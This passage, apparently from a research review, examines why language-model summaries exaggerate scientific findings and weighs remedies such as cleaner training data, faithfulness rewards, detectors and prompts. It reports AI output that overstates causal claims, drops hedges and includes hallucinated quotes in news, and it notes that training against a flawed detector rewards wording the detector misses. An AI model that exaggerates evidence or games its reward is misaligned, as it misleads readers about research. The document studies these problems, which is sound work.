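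| Pretraining continues on press releases with the exaggeration corrected | The base model and the assistant both exaggerate less | The assistant exaggerates as much as before | Both exaggerate less, but the assistant still exceeds the base model |
| Preference training uses either raters' ordinary choices or rewards for hedges that match the paper | Ordinary choices barely change the rate, and rewarding hedges lowers it | Ordinary choices raise a low rate, and rewarding hedges keeps it low | Ordinary choices raise a rate that is already substantial, and rewarding hedges lowers it |

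Comparing base models with assistants is the simplest experiment and should come first. The assistant should write summaries both with and without the chat format, and all summaries should have the same number of sentences, so that length does not affect the result. Coders should not know which model wrote which summary.

Base models are awkward to test because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. They may repeat themselves or drift into commentary, which Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to remove. In a test of exaggeration, a second model might change the wording, so keeping only the first few sentences would be safer. Including sample summaries in the prompt would make the base model more likely to write a summary, but would also influence how broad its claims are.

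Peters and Chin-Yee had only 80 medical abstracts that a model could broaden, which may be too few to compare a base model with an assistant. If the base model broadened 35% of its abstracts and the assistant 50%, researchers would need about 170 abstracts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both models on the same abstracts would probably reduce this number.

If the assistant exaggerates more often than its base model, running the base model at several temperatures would help to explain why. If the base model exaggerated as often as the assistant at a low temperature, the increase could be explained just by probability becoming concentrated on wording that was already likely. If the base model exaggerated much less often than the assistant at every temperature, post-training must have changed which wording the model is most likely to produce.

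Both the base model and the assistant should receive prompts that name a genre, such as a press release or an expert digest. Reinhart and colleagues found that assistants kept a dense, noun-heavy style even when asked to match informal writing, so an assistant may also ignore the differences between these genres. If it does, but its base model adapts to each genre, post-training would have replaced several styles learned in pretraining with one.

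Researchers could continue pretraining two copies of a base model, one on original press releases and the other on the same releases after editors had matched each claim to the paper. Both copies would then go through identical post-training. Leaving press releases out of the extra text would be a weaker test, because the model would already have learned from earlier ones. To exclude them entirely, researchers would have to restart pretraining.

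A drop in exaggeration after rewarding hedges would not show where the habit came from, because preference training can weaken a habit from any source. It would be more informative to compare a copy of the model trained on raters' ordinary choices with one trained only on example answers. If the first exaggerated more, preference training would be adding to the problem. Training another copy on pairs of answers with equally broad claims and the same number of hedges would show whether raters' preference for bold wording was responsible.

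The mixed outcome seems the most likely, since broad claims are common in human writing about research and post-training changes how models write. Neither stage would then account for a fixed share of the exaggeration, because preference training multiplies the odds that a model already has. Suppose a base model exaggerates in 40% of summaries and the assistant trained from it in 75%. If correcting the press releases halved the base model's odds, its rate would fall to 25%, and the same post-training would produce an assistant that exaggerates in 60%.

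## Whether human writing can still serve as a baseline

The British and Dutch press releases behind most of the human rates date from 2011 to 2015, so people wrote them. Human authorship has not been a safe assumption since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and exaggeration rates from a new sample of press releases would reflect both human and model writing.

Suppose people exaggerate in a share *h* of their texts and models in a share *m*, and models wrote a share *a* of the supposedly human sample. The sample's rate is then (1 − *a*)*h* + *am*, and the gap between the models and this baseline is

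*m* − [(1 − *a*)*h* + *am*] = (1 − *a*)(*m* − *h*).

If people exaggerate in 30% of texts and models in 50%, the true gap is 20 percentage points. The measured gap falls to 15 points if models wrote a quarter of the supposedly human texts, and to 4 if they wrote 80%. A study could therefore find that models are hardly worse than people only because models had written most of the "human" texts. The effect is probably weaker in practice, since press officers edit chatbot output.

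### AI in press releases

In a 2025 paper in *Patterns*, James Zou of Stanford University and his team estimated that AI had generated nearly a quarter of corporate press releases since ChatGPT's launch. Scimex posted the publisher's announcement under the title *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. The team collected text up to September 2024, including releases from three American distribution services. Science and technology releases had the highest rate at the end of 2023. In United Nations press releases, the share rose from 3% in early 2023 to more than 13% in late 2024.

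The publisher titled its announcement "AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024". Zou used the more cautious phrase "AI-assisted writing".

The team's detection program estimates the share of AI text in a large collection, but it can't determine whether AI wrote a particular release. It relies on differences in how often people and models use certain words. If a word appears in 10% of human texts, 40% of AI texts and 17.5% of the collection, the estimated share of AI texts is 25%. The program finds the share that best fits the frequencies of many words at once.

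Zou considers the estimates a lower bound, because the program is poor at recognising AI text that people have heavily edited. It flagged 1.5% of the texts from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms probably add little to the estimates. The choice of AI texts used for comparison may matter more. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two teams using this general approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 35% and 18%.

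Surveys give higher figures. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 1,000 people in the field. But someone who uses AI for one release in ten would presumably count as a user, so the share of releases written with AI could be much lower.

Most corporate releases don't report research, so they are also a poor guide to university releases. No one seems to have published a similar estimate for university releases. The best available evidence is a survey of German university press offices that Henke and Begenat (2026) ran for the third time in 2025 and reported in *Generative KI in der Hochschulkommunikation* ("Generative AI in university communication"). Of the 64 offices that took part, 84% used text generators at least monthly and 36% daily. Henke's *The new normal* reported monthly use of 22% in 2023 and 59% in 2024,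 based on the earlier surveys.

The offices commonly use AI to write and revise press releases, simplify complex research and generate headlines. Exaggeration is most likely to appear in headlines and simplified claims. Official records may not show which releases involved AI, because 69% of the respondents thought their office used AI more than the office officially discussed. But an office that uses a chatbot every month may still write most of its releases without one, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how many releases are affected.

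### AI in newspapers

News stories contain less AI text than press releases do, at least in the United States. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 online articles from summer 2025 through the detector Pangram, which labelled 9.1% of them partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was higher for articles on science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%).

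Unlike Zou's program, Pangram labels individual articles. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it, but it seems to raise few false alarms. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022.

The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. A new sample of stories from large newspapers might therefore still be a fair human baseline, if AI text is no more common in their science coverage than in the rest. However, a journalist can pass on AI text without using AI. Pangram labelled one article, about a grant to add shade and greenery to schools, as human but flagged a quote in it that someone had probably supplied to the reporter. Journalists who copy from university press releases could pass on exaggerated claims in the same way.

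Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Some of the gap may arise because small newspapers use more AI and may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

These errors are different from exaggeration. A story can contain an invented quote without presenting a correlation as a cause, and vice versa. The audit therefore suggests that AI-written news is less reliable, but not that it exaggerates research more often.

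### AI in the papers themselves

Scientists now use AI in most biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues examined almost 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025, looking for 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that by December 2025, 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI writing or editing.

Earlier estimates were much lower because they counted only the rise in a word's use. For example, Holzwarth and colleagues expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", based on the trend before ChatGPT, but 50% did. The rise of 17 percentage points understates AI use, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, their share *b* would satisfy

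0.50 = (1 − *b*) × 0.33 + *b*,

which gives 25%. Not every AI-assisted abstract does, so the true share must be higher still. Holzwarth and colleagues then counted abstracts that contained any of a large set of such words. Nearly every AI-assisted abstract should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the actual share.

The 89% includes papers whose authors only had a chatbot polish a few paragraphs, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote most of the text. The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend, but some people may have picked up the style of chatbots, while others avoid words they associate with AI.

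AI editing of papers can also distort measurements of exaggeration, because press releases are judged against the paper. If chatbots make abstracts bolder, press releases will seem to exaggerate less even if their own claims haven't changed. The Cardiff researchers used the abstract and discussion as their standard, and these are the sections where Holzwarth and colleagues now find the most AI use. In passages of equal length, the rates of AI use in December 2025 were 67% for abstracts and 68% for discussions, compared with 32% for methods sections.

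Existing studies are less affected. Peters and Chin-Yee used abstracts from the end of 2023, and only about 9% of that year's biomedical abstracts showed signs of AI. A new British study would also be less affected than most, because the 2025 estimate for UK papers was 28%, compared with 85% for South Korea.

### Hedging since 2022

It is less clear whether AI has made papers bolder. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared abstracts from four machine-learning conferences before and after ChatGPT's release. The use of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The use of assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" hardly changed.

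The drop is small in absolute terms, about one hedge fewer in every 13 abstracts of average length (177 words). Jang and colleagues suggest that AI removes expressions of doubt, since they would expect a change in research norms to increase assertive words too. This isn't a strong argument, because scientists could hedge less without writing "prove" more often. Comparing two periods also can't show whether hedging was already falling before ChatGPT.

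Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, dealt with this by estimating how much the monthly trend in each feature changed after November 2022. They used 638,937 abstracts from arXiv and medRxiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. The table gives the change in slope per year, in standard deviations of the feature before November 2022.

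| Abstracts | Hedging | Words expressing certainty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | −1.31 | 1.10 (not significant) |
| arXiv, quantitative biology | −0.56 | 0.65 (not significant) |
| arXiv, statistics | −0.98 | 0.70 |
| medRxiv, medicine | 0.81 | 1.39 |

The change in slope can be negative even while hedging is still increasing. If hedging had been rising by three units a year and then rose by only one, the change would be −2.

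Medicine matters most here because most research on exaggeration is about health. In medical abstracts, the trend in hedging turned upwards. Words expressing certainty also became more common relative to their earlier trend, so these abstracts may be gaining both kinds of word. But medRxiv's records begin in June 2019, so most of its "before" period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when both the topics and the writing may have been unusual.

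Hubarava and Ineichen don't claim that AI caused any of these changes. When they reran the analysis with earlier dates instead of November 2022, they often found smaller changes in the same direction, so some of the change began before ChatGPT. They published the results of this check for five features, which don't include hedging.

### What word counts can show

Counting words is easy enough to do across hundreds of thousands of papers, and it can reveal changes in a field's style. But because it doesn't compare claims with the evidence, it can't establish that papers exaggerate more. Hedges would also become rarer if better studies left researchers less uncertain.

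The effect of removing a hedge depends on the claim. Dropping "may" from "may reduce" raises the claim two levels on the Cardiff scale, from conditional to unconditional cause, but dropping it from "may be associated with" leaves a plain correlation.

Word lists also miss much of the caution in a text. "This study cannot show cause" contains none of Jang and colleagues' ten hedges. Their list includes "potentially" but not "potential", a word Holzwarth and colleagues associate with AI. An abstract that changes "may be a treatment" to "is a potential treatment" would therefore have one fewer hedge by this count but would hardly be bolder. Hedge counts also don't detect a change from "lowered" to "lowers", the most common form of overgeneralisation in model summaries.

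A better test would be to have coders apply both exaggeration schemes to abstracts from before and after 2022, matched by field and study design. They would need to judge the abstracts' claims against the studies' methods and results.

### Finding text that people wrote

The simplest human baseline is text written before 2023. The date of writing matters more than the date of publication, so Jang and colleagues counted papers from a 2023 conference as human because the submission deadline was in September 2022. A slightly later cut-off may be safe in some fields. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that engineering and computer science adopted AI rapidly in 2023, while psychology showed no significant change until 2024.

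Older human writing has two drawbacks as a baseline. Press officers' habits change, as the fall in overstated causal claims between 2014 and 2015 suggests, so an old rate of exaggeration may not reflect how people write now. A model asked to summarise an old paper may also have been trained on its press release, and could repeat the release's exaggeration. A fair comparison needs people and models to write about the same papers, preferably ones that were not in the models' training data.

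For new papers, researchers would have to verify who wrote the human versions. They could pay science writers to work without AI under supervision, or use press offices that don't write with it, such as the one at Science. Asking authors or looking for a disclosure is not enough. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspaper articles that the AI detector Pangram had flagged and found no disclosure of AI use in 193 of them. Detectors can remove obvious cases, but they may leave heavily edited AI text in the sample.

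### Model text in later training data

AI-written releases and papers can also end up in the training data of later models, along with any exaggeration in them. Suppose people leave out the hedge in 60% of sentences about some kind of finding, and post-training raises a model's rate to 80%. If that model writes a quarter of the next model's training text on such findings, and people write the rest, 65% of those sentences will lack a hedge. The same post-training would then raise the next model's rate to about 83%.

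The rate would level off below 100% because people would still write some of the text. It would level off at about 84% if models always write a quarter of the text, and at about 94% if they always write three-quarters. This assumes that people's own writing stays the same and that developers don't filter out AI text. Some filters could raise the rate. For example, a filter that favours pages resembling chatbot conversations may keep AI text more often than human text.

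Hubarava and Ineichen raise the possibility of such feedback but did not measure it, and neither did the other studies of AI use in papers and news. In a possible hint of it, Jang and colleagues found that abstracts written by two older models matched the originals less well for papers from after ChatGPT's release than for earlier ones. Newer models did about as well or better on the later papers. Jang and colleagues suggest that the newer models had adapted to recent writing. But the later papers were 48% longer, and the software cut each paper to fit the model's input limit, so the older models may have seen less of the text. The test also measured similarity of wording rather than strength of claims.

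Researchers could test whether AI-written text makes later models hedge less by training one small model on press releases from before 2023 and another on recent releases about similar research. If the second model was less likely to hedge when given the same abstracts, the recent text would be causing the difference. Researchers would still have to rule out a change in how people write before attributing that difference to AI.

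## Which remedies each explanation supports

If models learned to exaggerate from human writing, developers should change the training data. If raters' preferences add to the exaggeration, developers should change what post-training rewards. If the comparison with people was unfair, models may not need special treatment, but their summaries would still need the same kind of editing as press releases. Few tests of these remedies have measured exaggeration, and most counted invented details, such as wrong names and dates.

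### Detecting exaggeration automatically

Most of the remedies need a program that recognises exaggeration, because nobody can check millions of texts by hand. Ordinary fact-checking programs label a claim true or false. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that these labels miss the subtle changes common in science journalism. A better program would find two passages about the same result and measure how the information differs between them.

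In 2020, Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a program to rate the strength of causal claims, then used it to estimate how often press releases turn correlations into causes. They counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim got a higher rating than the abstract's. However, the labelled sentences came from unrelated abstracts and releases, so they could not be used to measure how often the program correctly compared a release with its own abstract. *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021) adds that the work covered only observational studies with structured abstracts, in which the main conclusion is easy to find.

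Wright and Augenstein (2021) tested the approach in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, using 663 pairs of abstracts and releases that the Cardiff researchers had already coded. The release exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 pairs, matched it in 406 and understated it in 113. One version of their program classified each pair directly. Another rated the two sentences separately on the four-value version of the claim-strength scale and compared the ratings.

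The programs were scored by macro-F1. For each of the three outcomes, this measure combines the share of a program's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the three results. A program that always answered "same" would score about 25 out of 100. With a few hundred labelled sentences, a program that judged pairs directly scored 47, while one that compared separate ratings scored 57. With about 4,500 labelled sentences, the program that compared ratings scored 61.

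The programs had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim ("reduces") and the other a hedged one ("may reduce"). This is a serious weakness because readers in the 2017 headline experiments clearly distinguished "increases" from "might cause". The programs did best on correlational claims, where readers noticed little difference between wordings.

Comparing claim strength also misses other kinds of exaggeration. In one of Augenstein's examples, an abstract called on manufacturers to stop adding sugar to fruit drinks, while the press release told parents to dilute juice with water. The release exaggerates the advice, but neither text contains a causal claim to compare.

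The best program used a small language model from 2019, and there seem to be no published results for current models on the same pairs. Current models would probably do much better, since even GPT-4 Turbo was good at recognising spin. But Wright and Augenstein put their data online, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. A fair test would need newly coded pairs, including many that differ only by a hedge.

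### Cleaning the training examples

Developers can remove or rewrite exaggerated summaries in a model's training examples. This should help if the model learned to exaggerate from those examples, but it would not stop raters from rewarding bold claims later.

Loss truncation is an early method for skipping bad training examples. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, note that the usual loss, −log *p*, grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It therefore heavily penalizes a model for giving any example a low probability, so the model learns to imitate bad examples too. Their software first trains the model on all the data, then uses a record of recent losses to skip the examples with the highest losses, which made up 60% of the data in their main test.

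Loss truncation depends on bad examples having higher losses than good ones. This was true in a sample of 300 news headlines, where the 35% that contained facts missing from the accompanying text, such as the day of the week, had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Crowd workers gave headlines from a model trained this way an average accuracy score of 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for the best standard method. Truncation doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the software also wrote several headlines for each article and chose from the most probable tenth.

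Loss truncation could make exaggeration worse. Suppose 60% of writers describe a type of finding with "reduces" and 40% with "may reduce". A model that has learned these proportions has a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51 on "reduces" and −log 0.4 = 0.92 on "may". Because loss truncation skips high-loss examples, it would tend to skip the cautious sentences and make the model bolder. It could remove exaggeration only where exaggeration is unusual, but the view that models copy people matters most where exaggeration is common.

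Later work found that loss truncation still leaves invented details in many summaries. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested five datasets and found that the losses of good and bad examples overlapped heavily. On summaries of Cochrane medical reviews, truncation cut the share with unsupported details from 69.3% to 42.7%. On the BBC summaries in XSum, it cut the share only from 76.9% to 72.6%. Using only the losses on details such as names, numbers and medical conditions brought the Cochrane figure down to 20.6%, but the summaries became much less like the experts' own.

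Some of the Cochrane errors came from a stock phrase. The experts often gave a cutoff date for the evidence that was not in the abstract, and the models learned to add incorrect dates. A model could also learn "this treatment reduces pain" as a stock phrase and write it whether or not the source text supports it.

Removing bad examples directly is simpler. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that filtering examples by the names and other details they mention made summaries much more faithful. But strict filters can leave too little data. When Flores and Cohan dropped every Cochrane example with an unsupported detail, only 245 of 3,568 remained.

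Rewriting unsupported sentences keeps all the training examples. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) tested this on summaries of hospital stays, where the patients' notes did not fully support 59% of the sentences doctors had written. The researchers used a program to insert wrong details into supported sentences, trained a model to restore the originals, and then used that model to correct the unsupported sentences. The table shows how the training examples affected the final summaries.

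| Training examples | Details that the notes did not support | Supported details from the doctors' summaries that the model included |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 47.4% |
| Strictest filter | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Rewritten | 3.8% | 54.0% |

A clinician who read summaries for ten patients rated a similar rewritten version 3.5 out of 5 for consistency with the notes and the original version 1.5. But the rewritten version was less coherent, scoring 2.7 compared with 3.5.

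The same method might work for exaggeration. A program could change "was associated with" to "reduces" or delete "may", and a second model could learn to reverse the change by consulting the abstract. This would be much easier for the example summaries used in post-training than for pretraining text, where press releases rarely appear beside the papers they describe. The view that models learned to exaggerate from human writing therefore supports a remedy that is hard to apply to pretraining text, which contains most of that writing.

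Filtering exaggerated summaries out of the training data can help even if the detector is imperfect. Suppose 20 of every 100 training summaries exaggerate, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the faithful ones. Removing the flagged summaries discards 8 faithful ones but leaves only 4 exaggerated ones among the remaining 76, or about 5%.

### Changing what post-training rewards

One option is to reward a model for stating confidence that matches how often it is right, as the Brier score does. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines that score with a reward for correct answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

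These rewards fit the view that post-training makes models overconfident, but they concern the model's own answers. To reduce exaggeration, a developer could ask the model how likely a paper is to support a causal claim, and score its confidence against expert coders' judgments. This would mainly improve the percentage the model states, and the model might still write "reduces" in its summaries.

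Rewarding faithful summaries is more direct. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had models write two very similar summaries of each text. Two automatic measures scored how well the text supported each summary. The researchers discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs where the measures disagreed about which summary was better, and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring summary in the rest.

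The table shows scores out of 100 from a separate automatic measure of how well Reddit posts support their summaries. The middle column is for ordinary preference training, which is based on people's overall judgements.

| Model | Before | After ordinary preference training | After training on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

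Ordinary preference training made all three models less faithful, which supports the post-training view. However, the drop was small for LLaMA, the newest of the three, and the measure of faithfulness was not designed to detect exaggeration. Preference training should still be well suited to reducing exaggeration, because the two summaries in a pair could be identical except that one says "reduces" and the other says "may reduce". Training on such pairs would not also teach the model to write longer or simpler summaries.

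When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare the overall quality of summaries, it picked the faithful ones over those from ordinary preference training in only 39% to 43% of cases, often because the others had more detail. A developer who chose between models by such comparisons could undo the improvement in faithfulness.

The definition of faithfulness matters too. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for four kinds of error: unsupported additions, wrong names or numbers, wrong relationships and contradictions. Writing "increases" for "is associated with" should count as a wrong relationship, but a missing caveat or a change from "lowered" to "lowers" does not clearly fit any of the four. The annotators also agreed less about medical texts than about news (0.46 compared with 0.67,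 where 1 is perfect agreement).

An exaggeration detector needs to be more accurate when it is used as a training reward than when it is used as a filter, because training favours any wording that the detector wrongly accepts. If the detector can't distinguish "may reduce" from "reduces", the model isn't penalised for dropping "may", and any other reward for brevity or clarity will encourage it to do so.

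Rewarding what readers learn carries a similar risk. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) measured learning by asking people the same six questions before and after they read a science news article. They then trained a small model on articles that had taught simulated readers something. Human readers achieved 78% of their possible improvement with the model's articles, compared with 72% with those of the best alternative system, but the raw gain in scores did not differ significantly.

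Soós and colleagues warn that optimising for this kind of learning could make articles answer the questions better but lose nuance, uncertainty and scientific caution. Their readers rated the new articles at least as accurate as the alternative system's, but the study did not measure exaggeration. If no question covers whether the reported research could show cause, an article can leave out that caveat without losing points. Adding a question about the main limitation of the research would reward articles that keep the caveat.

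### Prompts and checks after writing

Users can't retrain a model, and most chatbot users can't lower its temperature, but they can change the prompt. General requests for accuracy are a poor choice, since they made most models' summaries broader in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) tried repeating one or two sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt. They tested seven prompts on six models and eight abstracts about yeast, which gave 336 summaries. Repeating sentences made the summaries share more words with the abstract, even when the researchers chose the sentences at random. But shared words are a poor measure of exaggeration, because changing "lowered" to "lowers" in a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of the words the same.

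A more specific prompt could require results in the past tense. This would probably lower the measured rate of overgeneralisation a lot, because the codes mostly detect changes of tense. It would help lay readers less, since tense makes little difference to how broadly they read a conclusion, and it wouldn't prevent causal exaggeration. It would be better to instruct the model to name the participants and keep the paper's verb for the relationship, such as "was associated with".

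Prompting can work wherever the habit of exaggerating came from, as long as the model can write a careful summary when asked. But the two explanations suggest different prompts. If models learned separate styles from human genres, asking for an expert digest should make them more careful. If post-training replaced those styles with a single one, naming a genre may do little, and users would need to state exactly what the summary should preserve.

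Another option is to correct the summary after the model has written it. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* tested this by using the model that had corrected the training examples to correct finished summaries. The corrected sentences were more faithful than the originals, even among sentences that copied a similar share of their words from the notes. Producing several corrections and keeping the best-supported one helped a great deal.

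A check for exaggeration would compare each claim with the paper and suggest a specific replacement. But a model may check its own wording poorly. ChatGPT-5 often recommended an unhedged generic statement for reporting a result, so it might approve the same wording in a summary. Asking the model for the claim-strength level of each text separately would probably be safer than asking whether the summary is accurate. Similarly, asking models to detect spin first made their ratings of treatments less biased. A person could then accept or reject the suggested replacements, as press officers did in the 2019 trial.

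### Comparing the remedies

The benefit of cleaner training data depends on what post-training does. In the earlier example, post-training multiplies the odds of a broad claim by 4.5, which raises the model's rate of broad claims from 35% to about 71%. Suppose the model inherited the 35% from human writing.

If better training data halved the inherited rate to 17.5%, the multiplier would raise the odds from 0.21 to 0.95, for a final rate of about 49%. Removing the multiplier instead would lower the final rate to 35%. To match that with training data alone, developers would have to cut the inherited rate to about 11%. Halving the inherited rate and removing the multiplier would lower the final rate to 17.5%.

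The table compares this case with two others that also end at 71%. The inherited rates and multipliers are invented.

| Source of the habit | Inherited rate | Multiplier | Final rate if the inherited rate is halved | Final rate without the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing only | 71% | 1 | 35.5% | 71% |
| Human writing, amplified by post-training | 35% | 4.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Mostly post-training | 5% | 46 | 54% | 5% |

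Comparing a base model with its assistant would show which row is closest to the truth, and so which remedy to try first. Besides removing a harmful reward, developers can reward summaries that match the paper. This could push the multiplier below 1, which would help even if all the exaggeration came from human writing. In the top row, a multiplier of 0.22 would cut the rate from 71% to about 35%.

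Checks after writing would help equally in all three cases. If a check corrected 80% of the broad summaries, their share would fall from 71% to about 14%. The view that the comparison with people was unfair supports checks more than any other remedy, because an editor can apply the same check to a press officer's draft and a chatbot's. That view is also a reason not to penalise every broad claim, since someone who asks what a study means for them needs some interpretation.

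These figures leave out exaggeration that a model copies from the abstract. Cleaner examples, new rewards and later checks would address it only if they used a detector that compares the claim with the study's methods and results, which is harder than comparing two sentences.
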